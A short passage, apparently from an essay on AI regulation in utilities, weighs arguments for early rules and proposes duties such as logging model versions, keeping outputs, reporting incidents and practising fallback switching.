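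Pendleton and colleagues argue that waiting has drawbacks too. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber attacks ever since, because protecting equipment after installation is harder than designing it to be secure. They expect the same problem with AI. They add that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. They recommend acting now, while heavy investment in AI makes the added cost easier to bear. Their comparison is persuasive about cost, but the internet's history does not show which rules would have worked.

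The two sides disagree less about duties that leave the choice of method open. A regulator could require operators to record which model version was running, keep its outputs, report its part in any serious incident, and practise switching to the fallback. None of these duties would have written a bad score into regulation or delayed the solar forecast by more than a few weeks. They are also more urgent than a performance standard, because nobody can recreate missing records after an accident.
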